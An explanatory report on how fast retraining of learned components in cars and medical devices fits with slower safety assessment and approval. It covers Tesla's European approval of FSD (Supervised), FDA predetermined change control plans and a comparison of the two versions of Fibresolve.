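# Fast Retraining and Slow Safety Governance in Safety-Critical AI Systems

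## The retraining loop and the safety loop

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, car brakes and ventilators. Engineers have become very good at building these systems. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, gives the example of commercial jets. At the 2022 fatality rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

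Some safety-critical systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include networks that detect pedestrians in a car's camera images and classifiers that detect disease in medical scans. Manufacturers can gather more data, retrain the component and release a new version, sometimes within days. The limits, test evidence and approvals that make the component safe to use often take months or years to change. Engineers, manufacturers and regulators disagree about how to coordinate retraining with these safety updates.

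The retraining loop is the cycle of collecting data and then training, testing and releasing a new version of the learned component. The safety loop is the cycle of setting safety constraints, gathering evidence that the system meets them, approving the system, monitoring it in use and revising the constraints. Safety constraints are the limits a system must stay within, whether they are set in law, in an approval or in software.

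### A driving system

Suppose the software that steers and brakes a car keeps misjudging a new kind of three-wheeled delivery vehicle. The manufacturer's engineers collect recordings of the vehicle from cars on the road, have people draw boxes around it in each image, and retrain the perception network with those images included. They then have to test the network on far more than three-wheelers, because retraining changes numbers throughout it and can make it worse at unrelated tasks. A case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong is a regression, even if average performance improved. If the results look good, the engineers send the new version to the fleet.

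The safety loop for the same car begins before any car is on the road. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each would cause harm and how severe that harm would be, and compare the result with the tolerable risk, the level of risk society accepts for that use. Where the risk is too high, they add safeguards, write them down as constraints and test that the car respects them. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the car, one claim might be that it stops for pedestrians on lit city streets. Track tests and simulations would be the evidence, and the argument would have to explain why their results apply to those streets.

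The car's operating domain is the set of conditions, such as types of road, light and weather, for which the manufacturer has shown it to be safe. In much of the world, an authority then decides whether to grant type approval, which a vehicle design needs before vehicles of that design may use the road. The UN rules on automated driving build on this system. After approval, the manufacturer and the authority watch for incidents and revise the constraints if necessary.

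Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives while a human keeps watch, gives a rough idea of how often a manufacturer releases software updates. EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes* (2026) already listed version 14.3.2 on 18 May 2026. Tessie's third-party software tracker, in *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), dates version 14.3.8 to 26 August. The version number therefore advanced six steps in at least 100 days, or about one step every 17 days at the fastest.

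Version numbers don't reliably show how often the networks are retrained, though. The notes for 14.3.8 list an upgraded stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward) and an upgraded vision network. They also list a rewritten compiler, which S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* had already headlined for version 14.3. Some notes evidently carry over from release to release, so an outsider can't tell which of the six steps brought a newly trained network. Several versions also run at the same time. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), the older version 14.2.2.5 was still going out to cars on 17 August.

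In the fleet studies on Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, the company sorts collision rates by road class, by whether the system or the human was driving, and by year and quarter. Those six version steps took about a quarter, so a quarterly collision rate can easily mix the records of several versions. The company also cannot directly control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

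### A diagnostic device

The maker of a classifier that reads retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease has a reason to retrain it even if nobody finds a fault. The data or conditions in which the system is used can change over time, such as when a clinic buys a new camera or its mix of patients shifts. This change, called drift, can make an unchanged model less accurate. Moving a device to a new place can have the same effect. The National Academies committee describes medical imaging systems that developers train on data from a university hospital and then install in hospitals with very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, so errors rise in places where cases that were rare in the training data are common.

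The maker collects new photographs, has specialists label them, retrains the model, and compares the new version with the old on images that were not used to train either. Before the comparison, it usually sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance against a reference version that the test will accept. With a hypothetical margin of two percentage points, the new version passes only if the data rule out a true loss of more than two points. A small test set often can't rule that out, even when the two versions score the same.

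A locked model does not change after approval unless the maker releases a new version. A model with continual learning keeps changing while in use, with no separate release. In both cases, the maker must return to the regulator for some changes. Under EU law, these are substantial modifications, meaning changes that the first assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

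In the United States, device makers most often apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the 510(k), a submission arguing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the data attached to the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), decisions on submissions from fiscal year 2025 took an average of 160 days at the office that handles eye devices. The FDA's review took 81 of those days and the makers took the other 79. A fifth of the decisions came within 88 days, and another fifth took 254 days or more. Two other offices, one for cardiovascular devices and one for a group that includes kidney and general hospital devices, averaged 154 and 155 days, with a similar split between FDA and maker time. These averages cover everything the offices handle, including dental and anaesthesia devices, so the figure for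 learned classifiers alone could differ.

The FDA has a stricter route for high-risk devices, called premarket approval. It took an average of 599 days in the first half of 2026, up from 402 a year earlier, according to an analysis by the investment firm BTIG reported in MedTech Dive (2026). That average covers only 23 devices, and a few outliers raised it. The FDA missed its goal for total 510(k) time on submissions from fiscal year 2024. Its draft goals for that time fall from 128 days to 112 over 2028 to 2032, according to MedTech Dive.

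Approval data cannot show how often a manufacturer would release a new classifier if it were free to. Driving systems have no obvious counterpart to the FDA's tables.

Writing the rules takes even longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. The National Academies committee expected that revising sector rules and technical standards to match would take a few more years. The committee thinks voluntary standards move somewhat faster than law, but neither is quick, especially when countries try to align them. One international working group formed in late 2023 to write requirements for AI in safety functions, and the committee still lists the group's specification as a draft.

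### Thirteen versions during one assessment

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer releases a new version of its driving system every two weeks, and a full safety assessment takes 26 weeks. By the time assessors finish the first version, thirteen more have shipped.

If the manufacturer ships each version as soon as it is ready, the verdict on version 1 arrives on the day version 14 goes out. By then, drivers have spent half a year using software that nobody had finished assessing. Hiring more assessors would increase the number of assessments but would not shorten the delay. A single team moves from version 1 to version 14, so twelve of every thirteen versions never get an assessment. Thirteen teams working in parallel could assess every version, but each verdict would still come 26 weeks after release. If each assessment took 16 weeks, which is the FDA's draft 510(k) goal for 2032, eight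 versions would still ship in the meantime.

Suppose the manufacturer instead holds every version back until its assessment ends. Engineers discover a hazard today and have a fix ready for the next release, two weeks from now. Drivers live with the hazard for 28 weeks, and for 26 of them the fix already exists. If there is only one assessment team and it has just started on another version when the fix is ready, drivers wait nearly 54 weeks.

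The two loops are correctly coupled when each version runs only where evidence supports its use and fixes for known hazards are not needlessly delayed. Releasing every new version immediately puts versions into use without that evidence, while holding them all back delays fixes needlessly, at least where a shorter check would have been enough.

Coupling the two loops correctly does not require a full assessment of every version. Evidence from version 1 may still support version 2 if the change can be shown to be small, which is hard to show for a trained network. Evidence can also stop applying to an unchanged version when the roads or patients it encounters change. Correct coupling also allows some delay in deploying a fix, since a rushed fix can introduce a regression worse than the hazard it removes.

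Accident theorists use "coupling" in a related but different sense. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) describes a tightly coupled system as one in which a change in one part quickly affects many others. Such a system responds fast, and the response may be disastrous. An update pushed to a million cars overnight after a single incident would be tight coupling of that kind, but it could still be incorrect coupling.

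### When one part changes alone

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) treats safety as a problem of control, which gives a general reason why lagging evidence matters even if each new version is better than the last. Legislators set constraints for regulators, regulators for companies, companies for their engineers and operators, and all of them for the machine, while reports on how well the constraints work travel back up. Anyone controlling a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of it and a way to observe it. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or inadequately enforced, and this can occur even when every component works as its designers intended.

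One way to lose control of a system is asynchronous evolution, in which one part changes but the parts that depend on it do not. Leveson credits the term to a 1987 work by Leplat. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the same inertial reference software, and it was lost on its first flight. In 1998 controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory, partly because nobody had told the operators about a change to a procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes. Pacemaker designers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, the hazard analysis needed to be reviewed even though the device had not changed.

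When a car's perception network is retrained, the parts that aren't updated could be the braking thresholds that engineers tuned to the old network's errors, the driver's sense of when to step in, or the safety case. A regulator whose understanding of the car dates from version 1 is using the wrong model to control version 14. The pacemaker case shows the reverse problem, since leaving a component unchanged is no protection when its surroundings change. Leveson's examples make the mechanism plausible but don't measure how common it is, and none of them involves a learned component.

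Leveson also notes that standards can take years to develop or change, and that a common response is to hand control to lower levels, which get their information sooner. When change is fast, those lower levels may have to add to the rules from above or modify them. The reasoning for letting a manufacturer approve its own updates is similar, and it leaves open who checks the manufacturer.

Legal scholars describe a wider gap, called the pacing problem, in which law changes more slowly than technology. Legislatures stall, agencies struggle to revise their own rules, and courts take years to decide a case. As a result, old rules govern some new technologies badly, and other technologies escape oversight altogether. The pacing problem describes the AI Act and the development of standards better than it describes device approvals. A typical 510(k) takes about five months, and the manufacturer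 accounts for roughly half of that time. Slow law can't fully explain the delay, because much of it comes from producing and defending evidence.

### Machine learning practice and safety engineering

The National Academies committee's main finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, which they will have to reconcile. In its best-known illustration, a leading image classifier labels 97 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, whereas safety engineers commonly ask for an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the 97 percent counts labels on single pictures, and a car can avoid a crash despite many wrong labels if radar, a second look or a cautious planner catches them. The committee also argues that training alone will not close the gap, so the rest of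 the system has to make up for the learned component's errors.

A difference in specification matters more for the two loops. A conventional component has a written description of what it must do, and engineers can check a changed component against it. The National Academies committee describes a learned component's specification as a set of training examples, so adding data changes the specification. Traditional development works down from requirements to design and back up through testing, to catch errors early, when they cost less to fix. Software teams increasingly work in a continuous cycle of development and release. Lee and colleagues note that a classical safety case largely settles once engineers have validated the system, until the next design change or certification cycle. If the system were retrained every two weeks, its safety case would hardly settle at all.

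Cars and many medical devices work in what the National Academies committee calls open worlds, where they will meet things they were not trained on. The committee calls an "outer loop" of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining a requirement for such systems. Some of the safety evidence can arrive only after release. Engineers test a novelty detector, which should raise an alarm at unfamiliar input, on examples they have already thought of, and no test before deployment can show that future surprises will resemble those examples. Yet the committee observes that most safety standards and regulations require the manufacturer to test and recertify a system when it changes, so a car that needs frequent retraining to stay safe also needs new safety evidence each time it is retrained.

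### Five proposals

Engineers and regulators have put forward five ways to keep the loops matched.

- Freeze the learned component at approval, and review every later change before release.
- Approve a range of changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that lists what the maker may alter without a new application.
- Approve the manufacturer's update process, by auditing its safety management system: its procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risks over a product's life.
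- Retrain freely behind a fixed safety layer, a separate part of the system that checks or overrides the learned component's outputs and does not change when the component does.
- Speed up the safety loop itself, so that evidence and approvals arrive at something closer to the pace of releases.

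## Freezing the learned component and reviewing every change

Under the simplest of the five proposals, the manufacturer trains the component, freezes it and submits that exact version for approval. Engineers can keep retraining the component in the laboratory, but a reviewer outside the company must examine each later version before it is released to the public.

A braking test on version 1 of a network is direct evidence only about version 1. Retraining alters the whole network, so anyone who applies the result to version 2 has to defend that inference. Freezing the network removes the need for the inference, because the version on the road is the one that was tested.

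A reviewer who sees each version before release can reject it or ask for changes while the software is still in only a few test cars. The manufacturer's own engineers may be just as skilled, but their employer loses money every week the release is delayed. Review also makes responsibility clearer, because investigators can find out after a crash which version was running, what evidence supported it and who accepted that evidence. Drivers benefit too, because they learn where a car tends to go wrong as they supervise it, and a fortnightly update can make that knowledge outdated.

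The price is slower fixes, like the 26-week wait in the hypothetical assessment.

### Learned and learning systems in aviation

Aviation regulators start with components that are frozen after training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is static once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. Engineers can assure each version of a learned system before release, much as they do with other airborne software. A learning system can change in ways that the evidence gathered before release doesn't cover, so its assurance would have to continue in flight.

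The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers train offline and freeze at approval, leaving learning in service for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying machine learning in aircraft. The standard was still a draft in 2025 and also covered models whose training ends before release.

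Even in aviation, the regulator does not examine every change itself. FAA rules divide aircraft design changes into major and minor, and a manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has already accepted, without first submitting the data. A minor change must have no appreciable effect on characteristics including reliability, operation and airworthiness. This is harder to argue for a network in which every parameter has changed than for a new cabin light.

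Defenders of freezing can fairly cite commercial aviation's excellent safety record, but it is weak evidence about how well the same process handles learned components. Aircraft achieved that record with software that people wrote to a specification.

### Tesla's application in Europe

Tesla's attempt to bring Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Europe shows what prior review involves for a learned driving system. In the EU, an authority must approve such a system before it goes on the road, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which said in March 2026 that the two had begun a joint test programme about 18 months earlier.

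According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that Tesla carried out 4,500 closed-track tests and 13,000 ride-alongs, and that there were more than 400 requirements. RDW approved version 2026.3.6 on 10 April 2026. Tesla had expected the decision by 20 March, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*.

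Tesla's version numbers for its car software begin with the year, so version 2026.3.6 almost certainly dates from 2026. The test programme began in 2024, so much of the 1.8 million kilometres must have been driven on earlier versions. In its explanation, RDW gives a single total with no breakdown by version. This is a problem for the idea that evidence belongs to the version tested, because an 18-month review of software that keeps changing has to rely partly on results from earlier versions. RDW may have had good reasons for carrying those results forward.

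The approved version was also about to become outdated. The Next Web noted that on 9 April, the day before the approval, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had announced a version 15 with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor.

Dutch drivers did not get the American software, so even a good American safety record is evidence about a different product. RDW warned that the two versions are not comparable. Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who manages type approvals at RDW, told Reuters (*Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*, 2026) that the European version monitors the driver's attention more strictly. European drivers also have no access to the American driving modes, which run from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", though they could still set a "speed offset", a margin by which the car may exceed the detected speed limit.

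Tesla needed exemptions as well as test results. The approval is based on UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, and an EU procedure for technology that existing rules do not fit. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that some exemptions were necessary because current law assumes separate systems for separate functions, while Tesla's software works as a single whole. Under the EU procedure, the applicant must show that the new technology is at least as safe as current rules require. Other member states may then recognise the approval or wait for an EU-wide vote.

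Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania recognised it within months. In June, Reuters (2026) reported on a letter of 30 April in which the Swedish Transport Administration asked for a vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to break speed limits. The Administration warned that systematic speeding "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that casts the country's vote, had not yet settled its position. Estonia and Denmark had considered the same feature and accepted it because the driver remains responsible.

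Finland took longer and asked a wider set of questions. Traficom viewed the system positively overall and thought it often made safer decisions than a human, but it asked whether a driver could take back control on a slippery road. A driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to grip it, possibly while the system is turning it. Traficom also asked about wear in older cars and about overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the cameras' view. At that time the driver could set the speed offset as high as 50 percent. *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reported that Finland recognised the Dutch approval in November, after Tesla had made several modifications. Tesla tightened driver monitoring under pressure from several countries, which may have eased the worry about taking back the wheel, but none of the published changes deals directly with overtaking.

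The EU-wide vote has not yet taken place. *Tesla FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that France, long one of the loudest critics, said on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Germany's transport minister had already backed a fast approval in October. But *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU approval. The software that member states approve may therefore differ again from what RDW tested.

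Officials have given conflicting accounts of what would happen if the vote were lost. In November 2025 RDW said the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands. The Danish road authority later told Reuters the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, which would also end the national recognitions. Claims Journal also reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a vote in favour would require the Commission to propose amendments to UN Regulation 171. Traficom expects that work to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use the new rules. Member states would thus turn a finding about Tesla's software into a rule for a whole class of systems. ETSC also objects that the committee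 meets in private and gives outsiders no formal opportunity to comment.

### What a later version must pass

Van Nieuwenhoven told Reuters that Tesla must have RDW check any significant software update to the system before release. This requirement adds to the general UN rules on software updates, under which authorities audit a manufacturer's update process. UN Regulation 171 has its own sections on identifying software and on extending an approval when the vehicle type changes.

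RDW put at least one set of changes through such a check in 2026. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that on 3 November RDW announced it had approved changes to the system at Tesla's request, including a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50 percent to 10 percent. The system also got a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) had reported on 7 October that Tesla had publicly offered to rename it. If Tesla applied at about that time, the check took roughly four weeks, far less than the original 18 months.

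That is encouraging for anyone who fears that every update would mean another 18 months, but the November changes were easy to review. A reviewer can understand a lower speed cap by reading it, and a name change doesn't require track testing. These changes give little idea of how long RDW would need to review a retrained driving network. Much also depends on who decides which updates are "significant". If Tesla makes that judgement first, RDW doesn't see every change before the public does, and the arrangement starts to resemble aviation's split between major and minor changes.

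The reviewer's independence also matters. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) summarises emails that Reuters obtained through freedom of information requests. When RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work, Tesla called the sum extremely high and withheld payment until it got an hour-by-hour breakdown. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest ways to adjust or reduce the testing. RDW offered to watch some tests remotely. At a meeting about over-the-air updates, it signalled that it did not want to go deep into technical details and did not question Tesla's update processes.

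RDW told Reuters that contact with manufacturers does not harm its independence or the thoroughness of its tests. A regulator has to talk to an applicant, and remote observation can be sound, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was sound here because RDW withholds its test data to protect Tesla's trade secrets. The exchange about updates is the most worrying part, because freezing depends on someone closely examining the second version as well as the first.

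### Whether delay costs lives

Tesla's main complaint is how long this review takes. When France held off on approval in July, Musk wrote that "delaying the approval of FSD in France will cost lives", as Reuters reported. In September Tesla announced that cars using the system in five European countries had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. If the software caused that difference, each month of review allows crashes that it would have prevented.

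Regulators answer that they are still trying to establish how large the benefit is. RDW said in 2025 that approval was possible only once Tesla had convincingly demonstrated safety. Anders Eriksson, a Swedish investigator, said that regulators "look beyond headline figures", according to Electrek. The French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said that France supports such technologies but "never at the expense of safety on our roads" (Electrek, 2026).

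They have reason to be wary of Tesla's figures. In the United States, Schröder writes, Tesla compared crashes that set off an airbag in cars using the system with a national count of all crashes that required a tow. Many crashes require a tow without setting off an airbag, so the comparison favors Tesla. The company also sent the American data to European authorities. Seven road safety researchers reviewed Tesla's methods for Reuters and found problems in the European evidence too. The sample with the system on was tiny compared with the one for manual driving, and Tesla's own professional test drivers were at the wheel. Tesla concedes in its small print that the results do not support causal conclusions.

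RDW's finding is narrower than Tesla's. In April RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and by June it was calling it "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". Neither statement compares the system with an attentive person driving unaided, and the argument about lives depends on something close to that comparison.

A rough calculation shows how many deaths Finland's wait for the system could have caused. By the time of RDW's June statement, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system, or 600 kilometres each in roughly ten weeks. Finland has around 6,500 eligible cars and waited about 31 weeks after the Dutch approval. At the Dutch rate, its drivers would have covered some 12 million kilometres with the system in that time. If ordinary driving kills five people per billion kilometres, roughly the level in northern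 Europe, and the system would have prevented every one of those deaths, the wait led to 0.06 expected deaths.

By the same calculation, early approval of a system that doubled the death rate over those 12 million kilometres would also have added only 0.06 expected deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the potential harm from either delay or early approval was higher than this figure suggests, and it grows with the size of the fleet. Both Musk's argument and the case for getting the answer right first are therefore stronger for France and the whole EU than for Finland.

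### Risks that a lock leaves in place

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues raise a deeper objection to regulators' focus on versions. They describe an "update problem", in which a regulator that has judged a medical algorithm safe and effective must decide whether to authorise only the version it saw or let the algorithm go on learning. They argue that this choice gets too much attention, because some of the worst risks arise either way.

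Locking a model does not prevent drift or instability. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer changes, as when a new treatment alters what a given test result means for a patient. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a clinic starts using a new camera. A model can also be unstable, giving different diagnoses to two nearly identical patients. A reviewer who waits for the maker to submit a change will have nothing to review if only the hospital changes something. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more effort into continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less into plans for future changes to the algorithm.

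Finland's review of Tesla raised questions that a procedure examining only new versions would never have raised. Van Nieuwenhoven had argued that software good enough for the Netherlands was "good enough for Europe", but when Traficom reviewed the same approval, it asked about slippery roads, hills and vehicle wear. These questions were about using an existing version in new conditions.

Defenders of freezing can reply that a regulator can also monitor a system it has locked, as RDW does. RDW has increased the frequency of Tesla's mandatory reports from yearly to monthly for the time being, and it can investigate or impose measures based on what it finds. Letting a model update itself would not remove the risks that Babic and colleagues list either. Training on recent data may correct for drift, but it can also introduce regressions, and it does not make an unstable model stable.

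Freezing also makes monitoring more informative. RDW reported no relevant incidents in the first 24 million kilometres. If an event has not occurred in *n* kilometres, the upper limit on its rate, with 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n* per kilometre. If one version drove the whole distance, that limit is one incident per 8 million kilometres. If thirteen versions had shared the distance equally, each would have driven about 1.8 million kilometres, and the limit for each would be about one incident per 600,000 kilometres. Pooling their data would restore the tighter limit, but would require assuming that the versions are equally safe. Fatal crashes are so rare in ordinary driving that even the tighter limit can't show whether the system prevents them. RDW's statement also does not define "relevant".

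The reply is weaker once monitoring finds a problem. Suppose the classifier for diabetic eye disease starts missing cases at a clinic with a new camera. Retraining it on images from that camera produces a new version, which has to wait for review. The regulator can act quickly only by restricting the old version, for instance by telling clinics not to use it with that camera. This stops the errors but leaves the clinic's patients without the screening until the review ends.

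## Approving a range of changes in advance

The maker of the eye-disease classifier could have predicted that clinics would buy new cameras. Before the first version went on sale, it could have decided how to retrain the model for a new camera and which tests the retrained version would have to pass. A maker can include those decisions in the original application as a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The regulator reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then release the changes in the plan without applying again.

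Approving changes in advance could save makers many applications, because they change their devices often. An application to change a device that already has premarket approval is called a supplement. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. The count covers devices of every kind, and a maker that retrains a model every few months could need more.

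### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. A maker would write down what it expected to change (its "pre-specifications") and how it would keep each change safe (its "algorithm change protocol"). Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The FDA gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it replaced in August 2025 with a new edition under the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan and six worked examples in the newer edition. The guidance is only advice, but a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and selling it is illegal.

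### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the changes the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number, each precise enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy, and making the device compatible with new sources of the same input, such as another make of scanner. A maker may also plan to improve the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The description also covers how often the maker expects to update the device, whether all hospitals will get the same version, and whether a person will decide on each update or software will make the changes automatically, as in continual learning.

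For the eye-disease classifier, one entry might cover retraining the model to accept photographs from any retinal camera above a certain resolution, so the maker would not have to name specific cameras.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It has four parts:

- **Data.** The maker explains where new images will come from, how specialists will label them, and how it will keep test images away from the people training the model.
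- **Retraining.** It identifies the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a measured drift in the data.
- **Testing.** It fixes the measures, the statistical methods and the pass marks in advance. Each new version has to face both the original and the most recent version, which gives some protection against a run of small losses. The maker also has to check that features it did not mean to change still work.
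- **Release.** It describes how it will install the update, tell users about it, monitor the results and, if necessary, return to an earlier version.

If a new version fails a test, the maker must record the failure and keep that version off the market. However, the maker may run the test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if someone loaded a corrupted file, but the maker judges the cause itself, at a time when it badly wants the version to pass.

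In the impact assessment, the maker has to weigh the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, because changes that are acceptable alone may be unacceptable in combination. For example, retraining the eye-disease classifier for a new camera might make it less accurate with the old one, and a separate change to reduce false alarms might cause it to miss more disease. The maker also has to explain how its tests would reveal such problems.

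Suppose the new camera reaches clinics two years after approval. The maker confirms that it meets the specification, gathers and labels images, retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the maker files the evidence in its own quality records, updates the labelling and releases it. Users should already know from the label that the device has a plan and its performance may change. The FDA expects a summary of the change in the maker's next application but does not intend to reassess whether the change was adequate.

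The FDA has therefore reviewed the method for producing the new version without seeing the result. A reviewer who only has the plan can't notice that the new images came mostly from one hospital, or that the model fails in a way the tests don't measure. But the maker chose its pass marks before it knew whether the new version would meet them, so a company that is losing money on a delayed release can't quietly lower the standard.

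### What still needs a new application

The worked examples in the guidance are hypothetical, but they show where the FDA draws the line.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing too much sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Skin-lesion software | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Using a thermal camera, or giving results directly to patients |
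| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Detecting abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better accuracy in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and more compatible X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

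In the monitor example, the maker retrains the model as the plan allows and then discovers that it can also predict trouble. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to submit a new application before it can advertise the new ability. In the stricter ventilator example, the change itself is in the plan, but the maker has to judge the model against a different standard of truth from the one it promised to use. It then has to submit a new application even if the model is better, because the old pass mark no longer means the same thing.

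Changes to the plan itself will usually need an application too. If the FDA finds faults in a plan that the maker can't fix during review, the maker can withdraw the plan, and the FDA may then authorise the device without it. The law also limits how far later devices can build on unreviewed changes. A competitor that claims its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the version the FDA reviewed, unless a later version has since gone through its own review.

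Japan has a similar scheme called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), which began in 2020. The Japanese regulator confirms a maker's plan for later improvements, and the maker then notifies the regulator of each planned change instead of applying for a new approval. An American maker normally records the change only in its own files, so the Japanese regulator should have more up-to-date information than the American one about what is in use.

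### Fibresolve version 2

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, sometimes through a surgical biopsy that can kill the patient. Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyses a chest CT scan and indicates whether the patient is likely to have IPF. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024 along with a change plan, which used the two-part structure of the 2019 discussion paper. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used that plan to produce version 2.

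Version 1 uses only the CT scan. Version 2 keeps the original network and adds a vision transformer, a type of network that relates each region of an image to all the others. The new network also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. Version 2 combines the outputs of the two networks, but falls back on version 1 if any of the extra information is missing. This is a much bigger change than retraining the same network on new scans, so a plan can evidently cover substantial engineering.

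The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, of whom 83 had IPF. Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF that the software flags, and specificity is the share of the other patients that it does not flag.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

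The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of minus 10 points, which version 2 met easily on both measures. It would even have met the two-point margin in the hypothetical eye-disease test. But the results don't establish that version 2 is better, because both intervals include zero.

A margin of 10 points is generous for a device with a sensitivity of 41 percent. A version that found only 31 percent of cases would miss about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 detects. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. This method is awkward because a smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and so justified a looser margin. The plan also required version 2 to meet the original study's targets, but these were only 30 percent for sensitivity and 80 percent for specificity.

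Version 2 correctly flagged three more of the 83 people with IPF and wrongly flagged three fewer of the other 217. The two versions disagreed about ten people, and the published totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones.

The gain is smaller still on the thin-slice scans for which Fibresolve is intended. Among the 40 IPF patients with such scans, version 2 correctly identified one more patient than version 1. In patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions had a sensitivity of 11.8 percent, so the extra information did not help detect early disease.

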